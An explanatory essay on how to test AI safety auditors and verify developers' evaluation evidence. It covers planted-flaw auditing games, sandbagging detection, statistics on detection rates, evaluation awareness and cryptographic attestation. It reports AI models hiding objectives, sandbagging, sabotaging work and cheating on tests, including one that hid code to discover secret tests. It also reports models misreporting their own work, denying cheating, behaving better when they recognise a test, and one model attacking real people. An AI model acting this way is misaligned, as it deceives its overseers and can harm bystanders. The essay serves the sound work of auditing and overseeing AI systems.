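Laboratories call this proficiency testing. In the United States, an approved programme sends the same samples to many laboratories, usually three times a year, and grades the results they report, according to *Proficiency Testing and PT Referral* (2024) by CMS, the federal agency that regulates medical laboratories. Under the bacteriology rules in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, a score below 80% is unsatisfactory, and a laboratory that skips a round generally scores 0. A laboratory that fails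 three rounds in a row, or three out of five, faces federal enforcement and may have to stop doing that kind of test, according to the State of Tennessee's *Proficiency Testing (PT)*.

Several rules are meant to stop laboratories from giving test samples special treatment. Under CMS's *Proficiency Testing Programs*, a laboratory may not analyse a test sample repeatedly, or on extra instruments, unless it does the same with patients' samples. An older text of the federal rules, *Subpart H--Participation in Proficiency Testing for Laboratories*, also barred a laboratory's sites from discussing results with each other before the deadline for submitting them. A laboratory that intentionally sent its test samples to another laboratory lost its certificate for at least a year.

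Staff who know that a sample is a test can take extra care with it. In 2015 the Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory, began slipping test samples into its toxicology section's ordinary casework, so that analysts couldn't tell them from real evidence. In nearly every other American forensic laboratory, analysts knew which cases were tests. According to *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, Houston later extended the programme to six disciplines to learn the error rates of its everyday work.

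A tester could examine AI assessors in the same way. To test fact generation, it could plant a flaw in a model, or alter a copy of a developer's logs to show that a safety filter was off for one group of users. To test evidence analysis, it could put a mistake in a risk report, such as the flawed answer scale that METR found in Anthropic's staff survey, and see whether the reviewer objects. The best-known experiments use models with planted flaws.

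### A model with a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave four teams of researchers a model trained to hide one of its behaviours. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe how Marks's team made it in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. Developers often train a model using a second program, called a reward model, that scores its answers. Marks's team trained their model on invented documents about 52 flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to answers that recommend films. They then trained it to exploit these flaws and to hide that it was doing so.

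Two questioning techniques worked on the original model, revealing relevant information in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples. Both almost always failed when Sheshadri and Gupta's group rebuilt the model from a different base. An assessor's success can therefore depend on details of how the flaw was planted.

Three of the four teams found the hidden objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*). A human team can play such a game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer, but an AI auditor can start afresh each time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI auditor that solved the same game in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when the researchers pooled findings from many runs. The researchers had used this game while developing the auditor, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

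AuditBench is a larger test, with 56 models. Each has one of 14 planted flaws, such as a quiet preference for Russia's interests, and was trained not to admit it. An AI auditor investigated each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong. When it used only ordinary conversation, its guesses included the right answer in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0%. On the hardest type of model, the average across all the tools was 22.2%.

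The auditor's success also varied widely between flaws. Using ordinary conversation, it found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of agreeing with users' mistakes in only 17. A tester could make the same assessor look good or bad by choosing different flaws, so a commissioner should ask for the result on each flaw as well as the average.

### Clean cases and false alarms

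Neither AuditBench nor Marks's game included any models without flaws, so neither can measure how often an auditor would report a flaw in a model that has none. AuditBench also doesn't penalize an auditor for making nine wrong guesses.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise led by the UK AI Security Institute. One team prepared five models. Two of them hid some of their abilities during tests, which researchers call sandbagging. The other three did not, though two of those had odd but harmless habits, such as using too many double negatives. A second team then had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging.

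It classified one of the five correctly. It wrongly judged all three clean models to be sandbagging, and considered only one model fit for release, which was in fact sandbagging. After another 80 hours, and with permission to train the models, it got two of the five right, slightly below the average of two and a half expected from random guessing.

The team gave a probability for each model, so we can calculate its Brier score (lower is better). It was 0.63 in the first phase and 0.45 in the second, whereas answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its probabilities. It had a reason to, because it could win outright only by giving every sandbagger at least 90%. They also warn that ten models (including five from a practice round) and one team are too few to estimate a detection rate.

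Anthropic's test of its own auditing went much better. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two clean ones. They then ran a light version of Anthropic's pre-release audit. A researcher with a similar role in the real audits studied an AI auditor's output and classified all five models correctly within two hours.

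The AI auditor alone would have exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Some of its roughly 2,100 transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, but the summaries and average scores did not show it. The researcher found it by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. Anyone relying on an automated audit should ask whether a person has read those transcripts.

The result is encouraging, but these saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did. There were also only three of them, and an audit that catches just 37% of such saboteurs would still catch all three about 5% of the time.

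### What a score of 17 out of 20 means

Suppose a commissioner tests an assessor on 40 systems, 20 with one planted flaw each and 20 clean. The assessor finds 17 of the flaws and raises false alarms on 2 of the clean systems. Its detection rate is 85% and its false-alarm rate is 10%.

The California official would want to know something else: if this assessor calls a system clean, how likely is the system to have a serious flaw anyway? The answer also depends on how common such flaws are. If one system in ten has one, then 1,000 systems would divide like this:

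| | Assessor raises an alarm | Assessor reports it clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed systems | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Clean systems | 90 | 810 | 900 |

The assessor gives 825 clean reports, and 15 of them miss a serious flaw. A clean report lowers the chance of a serious flaw from 10% to 15/825, or 1.8%. An alarm raises the chance to 85/175, or 49%, which is a good reason to investigate but doesn't prove that there is a flaw.

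These figures are uncertain because 20 cases is a small sample. At 95% confidence, detecting 17 out of 20 flaws is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 64% to 95%. At a detection rate of 64%, the assessor would miss 36 of the 100 flawed systems, so 36 of the 846 systems with clean reports would be flawed, or 4.3%. At a detection rate of 95%, the figure would be 0.6%. A cautious official should use the 4.3%. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, since 2 false alarms out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 30%. At 30%, an alarm would raise the chance of a flaw to only 24%.

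Testing on more cases would measure an assessor's accuracy more precisely. An assessor that found 170 of 200 planted flaws would have a true rate between about 79% and 89%. Few human teams could investigate 200 systems, but an AI auditor could. Each system would need a different flaw, though. Sheshadri and Ewart's group ran their auditor 16 times on each model with each set of tools. Those runs show how reliably it finds those 14 flaws, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would do on a fifteenth.

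Nobody knows how common serious flaws are in frontier AI systems, and the result depends heavily on the assumption of one in ten. If half of all systems had a serious flaw, a system given a clean report by the same assessor would still have a 14% chance of having one. A clean report should therefore reassure the official less if the developer has a bad record. The official also shouldn't treat the chance of a flaw as the chance of a catastrophe, because most flaws won't cause one.

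An assessor can protect its score by answering "inconclusive" whenever a case is hard. The commissioner should publish how often the assessor gave that answer, with separate figures for flawed and clean systems.

### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

The 85% applies only to flaws like the ones in the test. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that the flaws in AuditBench are easier to find than natural ones. Training one narrow habit into a model changes a small and recognisable part of it, whereas a flaw that develops during ordinary training may be more spread out. Taylor and colleagues suggest that the flaws in their own test may be harder to find than natural ones, because one team tried to fool the other and nobody tries to hide an accidental flaw. Both could be right, so a commissioner can't correct for the difference just by raising or lowering the score.

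A commissioner can plant the same flaws by several methods and give the most weight to the worst result. In AuditBench, the best tool succeeded in 87% of runs on one type of model, but on the hardest type no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. A commissioner that had tested the best tool only on the first type would have trusted it far too much.

Real flaws that were discovered later would make even better test cases. For example, a tester could give an assessor logs from the period when Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were off for contractors, with identifying details changed, and see whether the assessor notices the problem. There are few such cases, and assessors will recognise the famous ones. Developers should therefore give new cases to the tester before making them public, as long as this doesn't delay a warning that somebody needs.

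### Whether the assessor or the model recognises the test

Anthropic's researcher knew that the five models were part of a game. Someone who expects to find a saboteur will probably read more transcripts than someone who has audited ten models in a row and found nothing serious. When assessors know they are being tested, their score therefore probably overstates how well they do in their everyday work.

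An assessor that regularly tests new versions of a developer's models could take a blind test like Houston's. The developer would slip in an altered version, and the assessor would know from its contract that this might happen, but not when. Whoever ran the blind test would have to step in before the assessor warned a government about a flaw that no real product had, and make sure that nobody released the altered model. Blind tests are much harder for an assessment of a whole company because nobody can fabricate an entire company for the test, although it would still be possible to alter one set of logs.

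The model being tested can also recognise the test. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, found that an AI auditor's scenarios were easy to tell from real use. The scenarios averaged 4.6% on their measure of realism. The average rose to 32.8% when the researchers gave the auditor instructions, tools and code from real use, but the scenarios were still far from convincing.

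The biggest gap in the known-answer tests so far is probably that they haven't included models that behave well whenever they suspect a test. An assessor could find 17 of 20 planted flaws and still miss such a model if none of the 20 cases involved one. Treutlein and colleagues list saboteurs that notice tests as one of the next things to try. Until assessors have been tested on such models, the official should not apply their detection rates to models that often suspect they are being tested.

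### Who should hold the answers

In its test, Anthropic made the saboteurs, supplied the auditor and published the result. This is a sensible way to improve an audit, but outsiders have to trust that Anthropic would have published a failure. A developer that knew the answers could also pass hints to an assessor it liked.

A body that does no assessments itself, such as the one that accredits assessors, would be a better holder of the answers. It would need developers' help to make realistic cases, but it should choose the final set and keep the answers secret. It could publish a hash of the answers before the test begins, and it should publish every assessor's result afterwards. It could also judge whether an assessor's evidence is clear as well as whether its answers are right, as the referee did in Taylor and colleagues' exercise, so that a lucky guess counts for less.

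Each test needs new cases. Sheshadri and Ewart's group released their models and training data, so any assessor can practise on them, but they can't be used as a secret test. The contract should also forbid an assessor from subcontracting test cases to another firm unless it also subcontracts its real work.

### What agreement between assessors shows

When nobody knows the right answer, medical programmes can use the consensus of the participating laboratories as the target. If a faulty sample prevents a consensus, every laboratory passes that round with 100%, according to MLO's *CLIA requirements for proficiency testing*. Government AI institutes have also compared their results on the same models without an agreed true value to check them against.

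In the first of these joint exercises, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) had its American, British and Singaporean members test Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available model. Their scores for the model on school mathematics initially differed by more than five percentage points. The institutes shared their code and found that they had set different limits on answer length and extracted the final answers differently. Singapore's score then rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%. On a reading test, the model scored 73.3 in Britain's run, 77.5 in Singapore's and 82.7 in that of the United States, which had put more work into its instructions to the model.

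The disagreement was more useful than the agreement that followed because it exposed a problem that Singapore might not have found alone. The later scores matched partly because the institutes had corrected their methods together. Assessors should therefore finalise their test results before comparing them, as they should with forecasts.

The network's third exercise shows how assessors who share a flawed test can all wrongly agree that a model lacks a skill. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two models on the same hacking tasks. Both models failed one task on all ten attempts, and at least some of those failures probably happened because the test environment couldn't fetch a file from the internet. The instructions for another task misnamed a file, which directly caused four failures in ten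 attempts.

In another part of the exercise, two AI judges graded whether agents had behaved safely. One disagreed with human graders in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. The judges were usually too lenient. Assessors who use the same lenient judge will tend to agree that a dangerous agent is safe.

How much a second assessor's report adds depends on whether the two assessors make the same mistakes. Suppose that both have the 85% detection rate and 10% false-alarm rate from the earlier example, and both call a system clean. If their mistakes are independent, they both miss only 2.25% of flawed systems, and the second report lowers the chance that the system has a serious flaw from 1.8% to 0.3%. If they always make the same mistakes, the chance stays at 1.8%.

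A commissioner can test how independent two assessors' errors are by giving both the same planted flaws and comparing what they miss. Suppose there are 20 equally hard flaws and each assessor misses three. If their errors were independent, the chance that they would miss the same three is 1 in 1,140. If they do miss the same three, the commissioner should replace one of them with an assessor that uses different methods, even if the replacement scores slightly lower.

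## Verifying the evidence behind an assessment

Two assessors with completely different methods can still both be wrong if the developer gave them the wrong model or incomplete records. So somebody also has to check the evidence itself.

Suppose that the California official's developer bases its "very low" rating on one test. It gave its model 1,000 simulated office tasks, each with an opportunity for sabotage, and reports that the model took the opportunity twice. The official could ask four questions:

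1. Is the model in the test the one that now works inside the company?
2. Did the developer run the test as it reported?
3. Do the records support the count of two?
4. Does the test measure the risk of sabotage?

Cryptography can help with the first two questions. The others need people who can read the records and understand the test.

### Is it the same model?

A model is essentially a large file of numbers, called weights. The developer can identify the model by publishing a hash of the file, just as an assessor can commit to a secret prediction by publishing a hash of it. If two hashes match, the weights are the same.

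The easiest way to use these hashes is to keep a signed log. Whenever the developer starts or tests a model, its software records the time, the model's hash and the settings, and signs the entry with a secret key. Each entry also includes a hash of the previous entry, so anyone who kept a copy of the latest entry can tell if somebody later changes or deletes an earlier one. But a developer could test one model and record the hash of another, and the log would still look valid.

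Secure hardware makes this much harder. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use a "trusted execution environment", a sealed part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read or change what is inside. An audit has five steps:

1. The hardware loads published software and issues an attestation, a signed statement of what it is running. It signs with a built-in key that nobody is supposed to be able to extract.
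2. The developer and the auditor check the attestation. The developer then sends in its model and the auditor sends in its test, both encrypted, so neither sees the other's secrets.
3. The hardware runs the test and produces one overall result.
4. It publishes a new attestation in a public log, linking the hashes of the model and the test to the result.
5. When somebody later uses the model on such hardware, the hardware checks the model's hash against the log and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with evidence that the audited model produced it.

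The last step would give the official an answer to their question for every task that runs on this hardware. It wouldn't show whether the developer also runs other models on ordinary machines, so the official would need a list of all the models in use.

An attestation should cover a system's filters, standing instructions and tools as well as its weights. While Anthropic's biological-weapons filters were off for contractors, the hash of the weights could still have been correct in every conversation.

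Schnabl and colleagues tested their design on Amazon's hardware with a small version of Llama 3.1. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on an ordinary graphics chip. (Their headline figure of 21.7 times is for a standard processor without the secure hardware.) They expect the extra cost to fall to as little as five times on graphics chips that support secure computing.

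They also had to compress the model to make it fit. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model, and the compression caused part of that gap. An attested test of a compressed model could therefore make a dangerous model look weaker than it is.

Anyone relying on the audit also has to trust the hardware's maker. Running the audit on several makers' hardware would let them choose which maker to trust, but a flaw in any one maker's hardware could leak the model. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* points out that the protection Nvidia promises for its H100 chip does not cover sophisticated physical attacks. This is a weakness when the developer owns the data centre and can open the machines.

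Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes similar tools for protecting secrets such as a model's weights. They keep data readable only inside servers that can prove they are trustworthy. They could also be a good foundation for provable inference, or proving that a particular model produced a particular answer. An outsider would still need a public record linking that model to a test result.

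### Did the developer run the test it reported?

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they did a calculation correctly without revealing its secret inputs, and it doesn't require trust in any hardware. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) uses such proofs to confirm a model's test results while keeping its weights secret.

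The developer first converts the model into a long list of arithmetic conditions that any correct answer must satisfy. Then, for each test question x, it publishes

x, f(x), π and H(W).

Here f(x) is the model's answer, H(W) is the hash of the weights W, and π is a proof that a model with those weights gives that answer. Anyone can check the proof quickly, and a developer that made up a better answer couldn't produce a valid proof for it.

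These proofs are far too slow for frontier models. The language model that South and colleagues tested had only 250,000 weights, but one proof took 46 minutes and needed a 219-gigabyte file. Checking it took less than three seconds. Each token a language model writes needs its own proof, so a 1,000-token answer would take about 32 days to prove if the proofs ran one after another. The only more recent comparison in noze's survey, from August 2026, was for a small, simple network, where proving took about 75 times as long as running the model.

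South and colleagues suggest saving money by asking for proofs of only some answers, chosen at random after the developer has published them all. Suppose the developer secretly used a safer model for 50 of the 1,000 sabotage tasks. If the official demanded proofs for 60 random tasks, the chance of catching at least one substitution would be 96%. But the developer might need to replace only five embarrassing results to get its count down to two, which would reduce the chance to 27%.

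The developer could also cheat without faking anything. It could run the test ten times with slightly different instructions and publish only the best run, along with a valid proof of every answer in it. As with secret predictions, the remedy is to log every run before anyone knows the result.

### Do the records support the findings?

The count of two depends on how a person, or more likely another AI, graded 1,000 transcripts, which are full records of what the model wrote and did during a task. Grading is difficult because models sometimes cheat.

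OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), a guide for outside testers, describes METR's test of GPT-5.4. The model at first seemed able to complete software tasks that would take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that it had achieved some of its successes by exploiting flaws in the test. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

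METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model hid code in its draft submissions to find out what the secret tests were. METR warned that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated such cheating.

Asking a model whether it cheated doesn't help much. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models the UK AI Security Institute tested on hacking tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it. A model's description of its own work can also be false. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a case in which Claude Fable 5.2 misreported the numbers in its own code, and peralice at first thought that automated graders had wrongly accused it of cheating.

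A second assessor should therefore reread a random sample of transcripts. If the graders missed five cases of sabotage, rereading 300 of the 1,000 transcripts gives the second assessor an 83% chance of finding at least one. If it finds none, there could still be as many as eight missed cases at 95% confidence, which is four times the number the developer reported. To rule out three or more, it would have to read about 630 transcripts. In a test where the official cares about a handful of cases, reading every transcript would be better.

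Nobody can read every transcript from a large company, and a random sample will usually miss very rare events. In July, Anthropic used AI to search about 141,000 transcripts and found the three break-ins by its models. If each break-in was in a single transcript, a random sample of 300 would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of them. An assessor should therefore combine a random sample with a targeted search for the worst cases, as the accounting inspectors do.

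Neither method works if the list of transcripts is incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) discloses that the July search missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic found them in August while assembling records for METR, and they contained a fourth break-in. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. The second assessor should therefore compare the list with a separate record, such as computing bills, before choosing a sample.

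It should also rerun part of the test, although the scores won't match exactly because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose the first assessor reports 60 successes in 100 attempts and the second gets 52. If every attempt had a 60% chance of success, two honestly reported runs would differ by up to about 14 percentage points 95% of the time, so chance could explain this gap. With 1,000 attempts each, a gap of more than about 4 points would be worth investigating.

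### Does the test measure the risk?

A test can be genuine and correctly graded but still measure the wrong thing. OpenAI's playbook lists what a report should disclose so that readers can judge this. The official could apply the list to the sabotage test:

| What to disclose | What the official should ask |
|---|---|
| The claim | Does the test show that the model *can't* commit sabotage, that it *doesn't*, or that safeguards would stop it? |
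| The content | What opportunities for sabotage did the tasks offer? |
| The system | Which model, tools and safeguards did the developer test, and do staff use the same ones? |
| The budget | How many attempts, how much time and how much computing power did the model get? |
| The method | How did the testers try to bring out the model's full ability? |
| Validity checks | Did they look for cheating, refusals, broken tasks, leaked answers and signs that the model recognised the test? |

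A model's score can depend heavily on how many tokens it is allowed to use. In one of the UK institute's hacking tests, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the higher limit. OpenAI recommends that testers describe a score that is still rising as a lower bound, and that they report the cost of each success where they can. If a model succeeds on 2% of attempts and each attempt costs $50, an attacker can expect to pay about $2,500 for a success, which may be affordable.

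STREAM, a standard for reporting test results, aims to let readers see what a test measures, how the developer ran it and how the result affected decisions. Experts from government, universities and AI companies helped develop the standard. Its first version covers chemical and biological tests.

The playbook is good advice, but OpenAI has an interest in how outsiders test its models. OpenAI asks them to run at least one baseline through Codex, its own programming tool. That is reasonable because many customers use Codex, but assessors should be free to choose their other methods. The playbook also doesn't explain how to design a test of whether a model tends to act against people's intentions, which is what the official most needs to know, though its list of disclosures is useful for such tests.

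### When the model recognises the test

The developer's model may have behaved well in 998 tasks because it recognised them as tests. The UK's AISI warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In its tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

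*Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found this ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the problem isn't limited to American models.

A model can suspect a test without changing its behaviour, so the official also needs to know how much difference the suspicion makes. In 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal activity suggested that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. But cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company says almost nothing about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

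Two recent experiments tried to measure how models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. peralice added one line to the instructions for a task on which Claude Fable 5.2 often cheated, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The model's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line had little effect on the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If the effect is real, though, Fable 5.2 could cheat almost five times as often in everyday use as in a test it recognises.

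In the other experiment, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in real use at OpenAI. The gap was in the opposite direction, with all six models doing worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed its score substantially. Giving it a false description of what the test measured changed the score in the other direction.

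These results may be consistent. peralice's extra line mentioned the benchmark's subject as well as saying that it was a test, so Fable 5.2 may have learned from it what the testers wanted to see. Either way, knowing how often the model suspected a test isn't enough to correct a test result. The official should ask the developer to compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in similar real work, as OpenAI has started to do.

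Testers also shouldn't excuse bad behaviour just because the model suspected a test. During the UK institute's July incident, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model thought nothing was real.

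### When a filter hides what the model can do

A developer can also make a model look weaker than it is without meaning to mislead an assessor. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a 319-page system card, the document that describes a model's safety testing. One paragraph disclosed that the company would deliberately weaken the model's help with building advanced AI. Users would not be told when this happened. According to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the methods included changing the user's instructions and adjusting the model's internal activity.

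Researchers objected strongly. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic apologised within about a day and said it would make the limits visible. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quoted the company's plan to openly switch flagged requests to an older model, Opus 4.8.

Anthropic had estimated that the hidden limits would affect only about 0.03% of traffic. But an assessor measuring whether AI can automate AI research would send the kind of request the limits targeted. Suppose a model can do 70% of such tasks, but hidden limits affect 40% of them and cut its success rate on those to 20%. The assessor would measure 50% and have no way of knowing that the true figure was 70%.

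Visible filters can distort scores too, but people can find out why. When Fable 5 returned in July after a suspension, its score on one set of debugging tasks fell from 86.2 to 25.9. Saxton (2026) explains in *Judge the whole stack, not the model card* that only three of the twelve tasks had reached Fable 5. A new safety filter had sent the other nine to a different model, and the benchmark counted each as zero.

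An assessor should test the model without its safeguards to find out what it can do, and with them to find out what an ordinary user could get it to do. OpenAI gave METR versions of GPT-5.6 Sol with and without safeguards. In September, Anthropic published scores for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which have the same weights but different safeguards. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that cybersecurity safeguards caused a 5.1-point gap between the two on one benchmark, even though the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

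The official has a particular reason to ask for this, because a developer's own staff may use a version with fewer safeguards than the public one. The contract should require the developer to disclose every filter or adjustment that could affect the test, and to record each time one did.

### A valid proof of the wrong test

Even if zero-knowledge proofs become cheap enough for frontier models, a proof of the sabotage test could establish only a statement like this:

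> There are weights with hash h which, when this program runs them on these 1,000 tasks, produce two acts of sabotage.

The statement would still be true if the model behaved well because it recognised the tasks, if the temptation in the tasks was too easy to resist, or if real sabotage would take weeks and each task lasted ten minutes. South and colleagues write that a verified result is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". Mathematics can confirm that the program produced the number two, but people chose the program and the tasks, and they have to decide what the number implies.

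A hidden filter could also get past a carelessly designed proof. Changing the user's instructions doesn't change the weights, so their hash would still match. The proof would expose the change only if it covered every step between the official's question and the model's answer, and someone competent would have to read the program to check that it did.

Commissioners should therefore pay first for complete logs, access to the model without its safeguards, and a second team to read transcripts. Anthropic's missing transcripts, its contractors' missing filters and the hidden limits on Fable 5 all arose because people had not checked or disclosed something, and nobody would have found them through a proof about the weights. Faked results would be harder to notice, so some may have gone undetected. Secure hardware will be worth adding when it can run a full-sized frontier model at a reasonable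 cost.
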